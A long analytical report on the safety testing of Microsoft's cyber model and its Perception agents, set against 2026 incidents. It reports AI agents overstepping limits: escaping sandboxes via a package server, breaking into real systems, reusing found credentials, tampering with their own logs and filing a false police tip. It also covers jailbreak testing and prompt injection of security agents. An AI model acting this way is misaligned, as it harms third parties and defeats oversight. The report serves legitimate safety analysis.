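There is good evidence that MDASH can change models. Microsoft said in May that trying a new one takes one settings change, and in its June experiment it used an Anthropic model for the proving stage. However, Suleyman and Gallot also credit the system's results to tuning the model and the harness together. The more closely Microsoft fits the two to each other, the more performance it is likely to lose by substituting another model, even if the switch itself is easy. Microsoft can replace the models inside MDASH, but customers cannot use MAI-Cyber-1-Flash in another company's harness, because Microsoft licenses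 it only for use in MDASH.

Microsoft has not yet shown that MDASH can work without an OpenAI model. Every set of models it named for MDASH in June and July included at least one from OpenAI. Microsoft could test Nadella's argument more strongly by giving GPT-5.4's share of the work to another company's model and publishing the cost and score.

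## Did Microsoft's testing guard against the same failure?

Microsoft says it tested MAI-Cyber-1-Flash on machines with no route to the internet. If so, it closed the kind of route that OpenAI's models used. But MAI-Cyber-1-Flash's failure to escape is little evidence that the sandbox was strong, because the model was so poor at building attacks that it probably couldn't have broken out of a weak one either.

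### What Microsoft tested

Most public information about the testing comes from the model card. After training ended, Microsoft's AI Red Team, an in-house group that attacks the company's models to find weaknesses, began a four-part assessment.

The team first ran benchmarks of dangerous abilities, including writing malware, finding flaws in critical infrastructure, building a complete attack and carrying out multi-step plans. It then used Microsoft's PyRIT software to attack the model's safeguards automatically. These attacks drew on more than one million jailbreak conversations, which are attempts to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Microsoft's security experts also tested by hand how well the model worked alone, used tools and reasoned through long tasks, and whether someone could combine several of its outputs into something more dangerous. Finally, an outside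 assessor examined the model and reported no critical-severity findings.

The figure of one million describes the material that went into the test, not the outcome. Microsoft does not report how many attacks succeeded.

Jailbreak testing also addresses a different danger, which is that a person might misuse the model. In July, OpenAI's models had a legitimate assignment and went outside it on their own, which a model could do even if it resisted every jailbreak. The experts' work on autonomy and long tasks comes closer to what went wrong at OpenAI, but Microsoft published no results from it.

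### How much does "isolated" mean?

Amir contrasted Microsoft's isolation with OpenAI's sandbox. Yet OpenAI had also described its benchmarks as running in "a highly isolated environment". It added a week later that the ExploitGym set-up gave the models no direct internet access, but the package server gave them an indirect route.

Microsoft's wording is stricter. The company says its "evaluation infrastructure" had no access to production systems, the public internet or external services. The more natural reading is that this term includes every server that supported the tests, in which case OpenAI's route out did not exist at Microsoft. But if it means only the machines on which the model worked, the statement would also nearly describe OpenAI's layout. Microsoft does not explain how its test machines got their software packages, which was the weak point at OpenAI.

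Microsoft also makes the claim only for "all benchmark testing". OpenAI's trouble began earlier, in training. According to OpenAI, an agent left the first note on the package server during a training run on 12 May, and an agent first reached the internet through the server on 26 May. Microsoft trained its model partly by reinforcement learning in environments where code runs, and the model card doesn't describe how Microsoft isolated them. Microsoft doesn't say where the outside assessor worked, either.

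A developer can also be wrong about whether its tests are isolated from the internet. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found three incidents in which Claude had reached the internet and broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and believed this was true. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, a partner company that ran environments used in the tests, had left a connection open. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither company noticed until July.

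In one of them, Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry after wrongly concluding that the registry was part of a simulation. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR, then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. OpenAI has also reported that its models reached the public internet during a test at Irregular that was meant to be offline but was misconfigured.

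After these cases, a bare statement that tests were isolated is weak evidence, however honest it is. It would help to know how Microsoft checked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) offers a useful yardstick, because in it the company admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and lists what it now asks of outside testers:

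- Verify the isolation before every evaluation, and allow no outside connection except to the model itself.
- Have the model try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Confirm that the tasks are solvable, because agents that are stuck often look for other ways to finish.
- Tell the model what it must not touch, as an instruction and not as a claim about the environment.
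- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and stop any run that goes out of bounds.

Microsoft mentions "strict controls" over tools, running code, the movement of data and human review. It does not mention an escape test or live monitoring, though it may have done both. The omission matters because OpenAI's problem in July was only partly its sandbox. Nobody was monitoring the tests closely enough, and staff misjudged the warnings. Microsoft says almost nothing about how its own staff would have done better. Amir also pointed out that nobody outside Microsoft has verified the isolation.

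### Zero on ExploitGym

MAI-Cyber-1-Flash scored zero in all three categories of ExploitGym, the benchmark from the July incident. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser) and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system).

For each ExploitGym task, the model receives the program's source code, a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it. CyberGym ends roughly where ExploitGym starts, with an input that triggers the flaw. The model must turn that input into an attack that runs code without permission and retrieves a secret string, called a flag. An AI judge then checks that the attack used the assigned flaw.

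Wang and colleagues gave each model two hours per task and switched off the standard defences that make attacks harder. They then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

| Model | Solved with defences off | Solved with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
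| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

Microsoft ran its own test with a simple harness and does not state the time limit or which defences were on, so its result isn't directly comparable with the others. Still, a score of zero is not surprising for a small model when four general-purpose models solved fewer than 2% of the tasks.

To get out of OpenAI's sandbox, the agents had to find an unknown flaw in the package server, turn it into a working attack and then move through the research network. ExploitGym gives the model a flaw and tests the second step. A model that can't do that step is very unlikely to manage all three.

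Some invented figures show why this makes Microsoft's clean record uninformative. Suppose a strong model would escape from a sandbox with a flaw like OpenAI's in half of all test campaigns, and a weak model in only one of a thousand. A campaign without an escape then lowers the odds that the sandbox has such a flaw by half if the model is strong, but by only 0.1% if it is weak.

Models of every strength sometimes exploited a flaw other than the one assigned. GPT-5.5 retrieved the flag in 210 ExploitGym tasks, but used a different flaw in 90 of them. GLM-5.1, which solved the fewest tasks, did the same in 7 of the 11 where it got the flag. The share of flags retrieved this way did not rise with a model's strength, but the two strongest models found far more alternative flaws in total. In a few cases, Wang and colleagues saw agents decide that the assigned flaw was useless and search the software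 for new ones, which is good hacking but also the sort of behaviour that tests whether a sandbox can contain them.

Isolation is still worthwhile for a weak model, because a sandbox can also fail through an open connection that takes no skill to use. For a model like MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, that kind of misconfiguration is probably a greater danger than a skilled escape. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude got into real systems with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Microsoft's model might manage something similar, since it scored 0.314 on CVEBench, a test of exploiting real flaws in web applications, which presumably means it succeeded about 31% of the time.

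### Unable or unwilling?

A score of zero can mean that a model was unable to build the attacks or that it refused to. Microsoft ran the benchmarks on the released version, which included safety training and which it had deliberately made cautious about ambiguous requests. Wang and colleagues warn that refusals can lower a score. They recorded 36 refusals by GPT-5.4 even though OpenAI had switched off its filters for the study. When they turned the default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked every attempt.

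The two companies' results on the same benchmark aren't directly comparable. OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals to find out the worst they could do, whereas Microsoft's published score shows what the released model does when someone asks it for an attack. Microsoft does not say how many of its model's failures were refusals.

The difference matters because an attacker may get round a refusal with a jailbreak or by retraining a stolen copy of the model, but can't so easily add an ability the model lacks. Microsoft's experts tried to draw out the model's full abilities, and publishing their findings would be more informative than the zero result.

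If the model cannot build these attacks, choosing a small, specialised model is a real safety measure. OpenAI was testing a powerful and unusually persistent prototype, so it needed its sandbox, monitoring and staff's judgement all to work. A model that can find and patch flaws but not build a complete attack would do less damage if one of those safeguards failed, and would be less useful to anyone who stole it. It would have these benefits even though Microsoft promoted it mainly as a way to save money.

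Wang and colleagues note, however, that defenders use working attacks to judge how serious a flaw is, decide what to patch first and check that a defence holds. A security team that can't produce such attacks would find these tasks harder, which may be one reason Microsoft kept a stronger model in MDASH.

### What about the system with GPT-5.4?

The case for a small model is weaker for MDASH as a whole, because GPT-5.4 handles MDASH's hardest tasks and can build attacks. It built 54 for Wang and colleagues. One began with five lines of code that crashed a developers' version of V8 but produced only a harmless error on the normal version. GPT-5.4 worked out the underlying flaw, used it to read memory it should not have been able to reach, and eventually ran a command of its own. The attack stopped working when the researchers restored the browser's defences.

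Wang and colleagues suggest that running several models and pooling their results could cover more tasks than any one model. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model, solved 157 tasks within two hours, but all the models together solved 239, counting some longer runs by two of the Claude models. MDASH combines models for a different purpose, so this doesn't show that it would do well on ExploitGym, but it is a reason not to judge it by its smallest model.

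Microsoft acknowledges that its model "may support higher scores" on these benchmarks when it runs inside MDASH with other models. But the model card's only result for the full system is from CyberGym, which doesn't require a complete attack. The experts came closest to testing the full system when they used MAI-Cyber-1-Flash in workflows that resembled real security work, with people involved throughout, but Microsoft doesn't say whether those workflows also used GPT-5.4.

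It is also unclear whether the statement about isolation applies to the CyberGym run. It appears in Microsoft's description of the Red Team's assessment, so "all benchmark testing" may mean only the benchmarks that team ran. Testing MDASH as customers use it also requires the test machines to reach GPT-5.4. Microsoft could have arranged this inside its own cloud without opening a route to the internet, but the model card doesn't describe the setup.

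The nearest equivalent to OpenAI's July test would be to run ExploitGym on all of MDASH, including GPT-5.4 with its refusals reduced. That would measure what the system could do at worst and be a much harder test of Microsoft's sandbox. Microsoft reported no such test in the model card.

### Did anyone outside Microsoft test it?

According to GeekWire, The New York Times reported that Microsoft had not given the model to independent testers before releasing it. But Microsoft's Suleyman and Gallot wrote that a third party had independently assessed it.

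Timing probably doesn't explain the conflict, because GeekWire's launch report already included Microsoft's statement that the assessment had taken place. More likely, Microsoft and the newspaper mean different things by "independent". The newspaper may have meant the public institutes and research groups that often test leading models before release. A security firm under contract to Microsoft would fit the company's description but not that narrower meaning. Or the assessor may have used the model on Microsoft's systems and never received a copy. These are guesses, and Microsoft could settle the matter by naming the assessor.

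The model card doesn't name the assessor or link to a report. Microsoft also doesn't say what access the assessor had, how long the work took or who paid for it. The only published result is that there were no critical-severity findings. Security assessors commonly use "critical" as the top grade, so the assessor may still have found high-severity problems.

Outside testing can be more open than this. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies, jointly tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their findings under their own names in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). METR and Redwood Research also disclosed the terms and limits of their work at OpenAI. Readers can't judge how much weight an anonymous review deserves, as they can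 with these.

Outside testing has its own risks, as the incidents at Irregular show. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK institute, which had deliberately given it access. Microsoft therefore also needs to explain how the assessor contained its model.

### Anthropic's report of October 2026

Similar failures have occurred outside OpenAI and outside tests of hacking. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It also got round restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal,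 state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September. Outsiders can't fully check that judgement because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and many details. It said this was partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

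One case, from 18 July, became public in more detail. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders. It filled in the site's form to suggest that it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police learned of this only in October, when Anthropic told them. The police found that the tip had gone into spam and never reached investigators.

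Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. OpenAI found the same tendency, in a far more dangerous form, in the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Microsoft's models probably have it too, since Microsoft also uses reinforcement learning to train them to finish difficult tasks. Anthropic found its July incidents by searching its records after OpenAI's disclosure, and it urged other developers to do the same. Microsoft doesn't mention a similar search in its model card, so its lack of reported incidents could be due to good isolation, weak models or less searching.

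The Philadelphia case also shows that a model's small size is only limited reassurance. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the police a false tip, did worse on Microsoft's coding test than the model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is descended from. Sending the tip took no hacking skill, only a live connection and a form. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has now cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, a precaution Microsoft says it had already taken for its benchmarks.

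## What could go wrong when Project Perception changes live systems?

Amir's second argument was that Project Perception has no sandbox to escape from, because it is built to act on customers' live systems. He was right about the sandbox, but Perception's agents have other limits, mainly their account permissions and the requirement that a person approve important changes. In late November 2026, Perception still seemed to leave most changes to people, so Amir's warning applies more to Microsoft's plans than to the current product.

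### From signals to actuators

Microsoft describes Perception as a stack of six layers. The lowest collects signals, such as alerts and records of activity on accounts and devices, from Microsoft's security products. The context layer turns these into a constantly updated map of the organisation's accounts, machines and risks, so agents don't have to piece it together from raw records each time. Models reason about what is on the map, and a harness coordinates the models and agents. The agents are the fifth layer, and the sixth is the actuators that carry out their decisions.

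During the preview, Microsoft's *Project Perception* product page defined an actuator as a way to turn a decision into "a real-world effect, not just a recommendation". Foley (2026), in *Microsoft's Latest Security Play*, noted that Microsoft gave no specifics at launch about how actuators would work. This gap is important because a bad repair does damage only once an actuator carries it out.

In a hypothetical example of how the layers fit together, a manufacturer has an account that copies files to storage every night. Two years ago an engineer gave the account full administrator rights for a migration and forgot to remove them. Its password sits in a script on a server that any office laptop can reach.

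A red agent searches the map for attack routes and finds that an attacker could use an infected laptop to reach the server, read the password and take control of the whole network. A blue agent finds no sign that anyone has misused the account, but rates the weakness as serious because so many laptops can reach the server. A green agent checks what the account has done in the past 30 days, finds only nightly backups, and proposes removing the administrator rights. An employee reads the agent's reasoning and approves. An actuator then makes the change in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions.

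The green agent might be unable to remove the rights itself, so the employee might have to do it. Microsoft prevents AI agents from holding many powerful roles in Entra, because abilities such as managing users assume "a human administrator with careful intent". *Microsoft's Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert* (Montenegro, 2026) says that Perception's agents get their identities from Entra. The restriction limits both the damage an agent can do and how much of this work Microsoft can automate.

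### Which changes need approval?

Microsoft says on its current product page that Perception asks for "approval before critical actions" and by default gives agents only the permissions their work requires (least-privilege access). Elsewhere on the page, Microsoft says that people approve "high-impact" actions. Neither this page nor the preview version lists which actions count as critical or high-impact.

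It is also unclear how far customers can relax the human sign-off rule. During the preview, Microsoft promised that "every high-impact action stays under human sign-off". But UNU's *Project Perception Is in Public Preview. Now Comes the Evidence Test* (2026) reported that, under the documentation, such actions "can require" approval. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* (2026) predicted that customers would have to determine which actions need approval and how narrow each agent's permissions should be.

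Montenegro, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, gave the clearest account of Microsoft's plans at launch. The preview did not include autonomous remediation, in which agents make repairs without asking for approval. Microsoft planned to add reversible actions later in 2026 and to require human approval for riskier ones. The table combines his account with Microsoft's later announcements. The last column is an assessment of what each action involves, not a description of Perception's features.

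| Action | Who decides | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting and investigating alerts | Agents | Reopening an alert that an agent wrongly dismissed |
| Isolating a machine from the network | People in the preview, with autonomous action planned for later in 2026 | Reconnecting the machine |
| Patching a machine | People, on an agent's proposal | Removing the patch and repairing anything it broke |
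| Changing an account's permissions | Probably people, though the product pages do not mention this case | Restoring the old permissions, if someone recorded them |

The red agents do not fit neatly into this table. Microsoft says they simulate attacks and validate the paths they find. If validating a path means trying it on the live network, not just reasoning about it on the map, the test could cause a disruption.

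Montenegro thought Microsoft was right to hold back, and pointed out that Google does something similar. Its CodeMender system rewrites vulnerable code but hands the finished patch to a developer. Reversible actions can still cause harm. If an agent isolates the computer that runs a production line, an engineer can reconnect it in a minute, but the factory can't recover the hours of production it lost.

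Neither product page mentions a way to roll back a change. During the preview, Microsoft called the agents' decisions "replayable", which suggests staff can review how an agent reached a decision. That would help them understand a mistake but not reverse it. UNU listed rollback among the things customers should test for themselves.

Waiting for people to approve changes can also cause harm. Microsoft (2026) reported that a phishing campaign using a criminal toolkit called EvilTokens took about 14 days a year ago. It recently saw similar activity take 85 minutes and grow from 10 targeted users to 3,000. A two-hour approval would come too late for an attack like that. Removing old administrator rights is less urgent, since the invented account had held them for two years. Microsoft's plan to automate isolation first therefore makes sense, because speed matters most there and staff can usually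 reverse a mistake quickly.

### A wrong repair that someone approved

Suppose the backup account is also used once a quarter to restore the company's main database and check that the backups work, which requires administrator rights. The green agent reviewed only 30 days of history, so it missed this use. Without those rights, the next restore fails, perhaps during a real emergency.

In this case the agents stayed within their permissions, the employee approved the change and the log is accurate. Identity controls can't prevent such a mistake because they determine who may act, not whether the action is wise. *Authorization and Governance for AI Agents* (ashwinijwaghmare7, 2026), posted on Microsoft's community site in April, argues that identity and permissions alone leave a more important question open: "Should this action be executed now, by this agent, for this user"?

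The risk with Project Perception is more like that of an administrator making an honest mistake, except that an agent could repeat the mistake across hundreds of accounts before anyone noticed the first failure. We can learn almost nothing about this risk from the July incident, because OpenAI's agents had no permission to touch Hugging Face and nobody reviewed their plans before they acted.

Human approval is the main protection here, but it works only if the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't or has time to find out. An employee who sees the same 30 days of history as the agent will probably agree with it. In a hypothetical case where agents propose 100 changes a day and 2 are wrong, a reviewer who catches three-quarters of the errors lets one through every two days. Better agents would make fewer mistakes, but a reviewer who has approved 500 good proposals in a row may stop reading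 them closely.

A customer can replace those invented numbers with real ones. TechRepublic suggested measuring the share of recommendations that staff have to correct. UNU advised testing approvals during a realistic emergency, when people are tired and hurried, rather than in an ideal demonstration.

### An agent misled by false data

An agent can also make the wrong change because its information is wrong, sometimes without anyone intending it. Montenegro warned that Perception's map is only as good as its coverage, and that real intrusions often start in places it is likely to miss, such as equipment staff installed without telling the IT department, unmanaged accounts and out-of-date inventories. In the invented case, the quarterly restore might have been missing from the map.

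An attacker can also supply false information. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or a file, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Security agents are unusually exposed to this because investigating an attack means reading what the attacker wrote, including phishing emails and malicious files. An attacker might plant a note in a file claiming that the security team has already cleared a compromised account. A blue agent that relied on the note might lower the account's rating, and no repair would follow.

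For AI agents that run on users' own machines, Microsoft's Defender software inspects the user's prompt, the agent's tool calls before they run, and the results the tools return. This can catch hidden instructions from any source. But a planted falsehood need not contain an instruction, and a false statement about an account may look much like a true one. TechRepublic also reported Microsoft's warning that attackers can tamper with a tool's description. An agent that trusts the description may then leak data through what looks like normal use of the tool.

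The red, blue and green agents all draw on the same map, so a false entry could mislead all three in the same way. This makes them less reliable as checks on each other than independent agents would be. At Ignite in November, Microsoft also let several agents use data from other companies' security products. This should fill some of the gaps Montenegro described, but each new source is another place where an attacker could plant malicious data.

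The July incident has little bearing on this risk either, because nobody tried to deceive OpenAI's agents. They were mistaken about how the test's scorer worked.

### An agent that exceeds its task

The July incident is most relevant to the risk that an agent goes beyond its assignment. OpenAI's agents worked around obstacles, partly by using credentials nobody had given them.

Least-privilege access is a weaker barrier against an agent that behaves this way, because the agent could use credentials it finds to exceed the permissions its owners gave it. Suppose the employee in the invented case rejects the proposal. The green agent's account can't change the permissions, but the red agent has just reported where to find the backup account's password. If the green agent signed in with that password, it would have full administrator rights, and Entra's limits on agent identities would not apply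 because the backup account is not an agent identity.

Perception might even make this easier. Its red agents look for routes through a customer's defences, and Montenegro reported that a message bus passes information between agents. In July, OpenAI's agents had to find weaknesses themselves and improvise a message board to share them. An agent in Perception that began to misbehave could already have access to known weaknesses and a way to share them.

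This is probably much less likely in Perception than in OpenAI's test, where an unusually persistent model faced problems it perhaps could not solve. An agent sorting alerts usually has a task it can finish. But Anthropic's experience with Claude shows that the tendency to work around restrictions is not unique to OpenAI's prototype.

Microsoft has since added controls for agents that go too far. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*, reported on 19 October that new features in Perception and Microsoft 365 E7 would assess each agent's risk. They could then block the agent from making changes, require a person to step in, or shut the agent down. Montenegro described them as a way to supervise AI agents already working inside a customer's organisation. If Microsoft applies these controls to Perception's own agents, they would address two of OpenAI's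 failures, in monitoring and in responding to warnings.

These controls also give Perception more power over live systems. If it misclassifies a harmless agent as dangerous and shuts it down, the agent's work stops, and the customer has to deal with another wrong but authorised action.

### Tracing who acted

After a harmful change, the customer needs to know which agent made it, on whose authority and on what evidence. Microsoft says Perception logs every agent action. According to UNU, it also records each session, including what the agents did and recommended, what people approved and where they intervened. In the case of the backup account, an investigator should be able to use that record to trace the failed restore back to the employee's approval and the green agent's proposal.

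Microsoft allows an agent to sign in with its own credentials and permissions, separate from those of any user, so investigators can tell its actions apart from those of the employee it works for. To keep a person responsible, Microsoft lets organisations name a human sponsor, who decides what access the agent has and how long its identity exists. But the sponsor may know nothing about a particular repair, and the employee who approved it may have relied on a blue agent's mistaken rating. Even a complete log of what each of them did would not settle who was to blame.

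It may also be hard to tell what an agent was able to do. Semperis, which sells identity security products, found that agents can inherit permissions through a shared template called a blueprint. An audit tool that doesn't account for this may miss some of an agent's permissions, and a customer could then believe the agent had very limited access when it didn't.

In the July break-in, some of OpenAI's agents tampered with the records of their own actions, and OpenAI was slow to connect the agents to the break-in. Perception's logs are therefore most trustworthy if its agents can't alter them, and useful in an emergency only if someone is watching them. If an agent signed in with the backup account's password, the Entra log would name the backup account instead of the agent.

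### Evidence since August

Foley reported that the public preview was for business customers who were already testing MDASH. A few days later, UNU accepted that Microsoft had documented approvals, permissions and audit records, but said this did not prove that they work. It called them "the scaffolding of governance" and wanted a record of how well they worked when an agent was wrong, manipulated or relying on bad data. Microsoft had not yet published one, which UNU attributed to the preview being only days old.

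Weston told Axios at the launch that Microsoft still had to "earn the right" to make the agents more independent, and that he expected customers to build up trust gradually. Microsoft currently advises customers to start with low-risk uses and expand automation as confidence grows. Still, Forrester's *Microsoft's Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right* described the goal as closing gaps "as close to autonomously as possible".

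The launch provided little evidence about the safety of changes to live systems. Montenegro reported Microsoft's claim that one workflow could compress about 146 hours of specialist work, but that figure doesn't measure how safe the resulting repairs were. The main demonstration traced an attack on a web application. Montenegro asked Microsoft about intrusions that begin with a person, such as a caller who talks a help desk into resetting a password. Microsoft answered that the same agents could pursue stolen credentials. He found the answer reasonable but still saw a gap between the demonstration and real attacks.

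On 17 November, at Ignite, Microsoft dropped "Project" from the name and announced that Perception was generally available. Customers can now set the triage and investigation agents to start automatically, before an analyst opens an alert. When the investigation agent finds an attack, it recommends a response, such as isolating a device or containing an account. In July, Montenegro had given isolation as an example of an action that agents would take by themselves later in the year, but Microsoft still described it as a recommendation for this agent.

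The green agents' role also looks more modest than it did at launch. Kovacs listed no green agents among those generally available. Microsoft's product page still says in one place that green agents perform remediation, but its FAQ says they "recommend actions". Perception may make some autonomous repairs, but this evidence suggests they are not yet a major part of the product.

Microsoft also said that the Triage Agent could handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. This figure measures how many alerts the agent can judge, not how often it judges them correctly. Triage changes nothing on the network, but if the agent dismisses a real attack as a false alarm, the attack may continue while staff look elsewhere.

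Microsoft quoted one customer, the German testing and certification company TÜV SÜD. Karsten Bode, a security architect there, said the Triage Agent covers many incidents and gives analysts "a helpful foundation" for faster and better decisions. His comment is evidence that the agent is useful for analysis. But analysts still decide what to do next in the system he described, so his experience can't show how well Perception would do if it made the changes itself.

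## Who may use these models, and do the limits leave defenders without help?

OpenAI and Microsoft both vet the people who use their security models. OpenAI gives vetted defenders a model that refuses less, while Microsoft gives approved customers a model it has tuned to be cautious and lets them use it only inside MDASH. Hugging Face had a different problem in July. It could already use the commercial models it turned to, but they refused to read much of its evidence of the attack.

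### How a request fails

Developers train models to refuse certain requests and run separate software, called classifiers, to look for signs of misuse. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company's classifiers check answers as the model writes them. If they find a possible violation, the system can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, then withhold the answer if that model judges it disallowed. OpenAI may also review the whole account, because a pattern across many conversations can distinguish an attacker from a researcher when a single request is ambiguous.

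An access programme relaxes some of these limits for people the developer trusts. OpenAI can turn off the classifiers for individual customers, but it has trained separate versions of the model to change what the model itself refuses.

### OpenAI's three levels of access

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, according to its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber for users in the highest tiers. Individuals could verify their identity on a website, and companies could apply for a whole team through an OpenAI representative, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported.

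On 7 May, two weeks after releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI described three levels of access in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

| Level | Who could use it | Intended security work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General users | None in particular, with the usual safeguards on |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Vetted defenders | Reviewing code, ranking vulnerabilities, analysing malware, writing detection rules and checking patches |
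| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, in a limited preview | Attacking systems with the owner's permission to find their weaknesses |

OpenAI showed the differences with a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. It asked for a working attack that a defender could use to check a fix. Ordinary GPT-5.5 either flagged the chat or offered a harmless alternative, such as a tool to find out-of-date versions. With Trusted Access, the model built a vulnerable practice server and the code to attack it. OpenAI then asked for an attack on a live internet address. The Trusted Access version declined and suggested ways users could check their own systems, but GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the attack tool and tried it on the practice server.

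That last request didn't show that the user owned the address. At the most permissive level, safety therefore depends heavily on OpenAI vetting the right people and monitoring what they do. It also depends on nobody stealing their accounts. From 1 June, OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive models to turn on phishing-resistant sign-in, while organisations could confirm that they already had it. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* reported that OpenAI would still block even vetted users from tasks such as stealing credentials and writing malware.

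OpenAI said it had "primarily trained" the first GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test, so defenders without access to it lacked permission more than capability. That began to change on 22 June, when OpenAI released an update that it called both more permissive and more capable, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

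### The government's part in releasing GPT-5.6

OpenAI began a preview of its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 June. At the US government's request, it limited the preview to trusted partners whose participation it had told officials about. Quartz put the number of partners at roughly 20. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer the center's questions.

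OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but opposed making it a lasting practice, partly because it kept the best tools from "cyber defenders". The company also had a commercial interest in a wide release. After the government approved a wide release, OpenAI began offering the model to the public on 9 July.

At about the same time, OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face, some of them running on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards. The government had spent two weeks controlling which customers could use the model, but limits on customer access could not have prevented the attack, because it came from a test inside OpenAI.

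### Daybreak Blue and Red

On 10 August, three weeks after admitting its part in the break-in, OpenAI reorganised access under Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers that screen security requests. OpenAI recommends Blue to most defenders, including those responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

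OpenAI measured how often each version would help with advanced attack techniques, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers raised the rate by only half a percentage point, so nearly all of these refusals must come from the model's own training. Even vetted users of GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's most permissive model, could still expect it to refuse about four in ten such requests, and security researchers had complained about this.

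The 2% for Daybreak Blue comes from a test made up of requests to carry out or prepare attacks, so it does not measure how often the model refuses defensive work such as reading an intruder's commands or explaining a piece of malware. That refusal rate would matter far more to a company in Hugging Face's position, and OpenAI's announcement does not include it.

A more permissive model can be worse at some tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test that included writing vulnerability reports, and on the standard version of a test of building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. These results contradict Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, which reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed OpenAI's other models at all tasks.

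Applicants to Daybreak must verify their identity, accept monitoring and restrictions on use, and make legal declarations about their work. From 1 September, OpenAI also required individual members to sign in with a physical security key. But a company can benefit from the models without applying, because OpenAI now lets firms such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and IBM build them into their own products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

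### Tighter limits on Astra

OpenAI rated its next model "Critical" for hacking ability, the first time it had given a model that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to let a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work first, and members of Daybreak Blue later.

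OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak and then, within days, to paying customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But Astra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse to help with hacking. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its training, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. It refuses a still wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI has flagged as possibly high-risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

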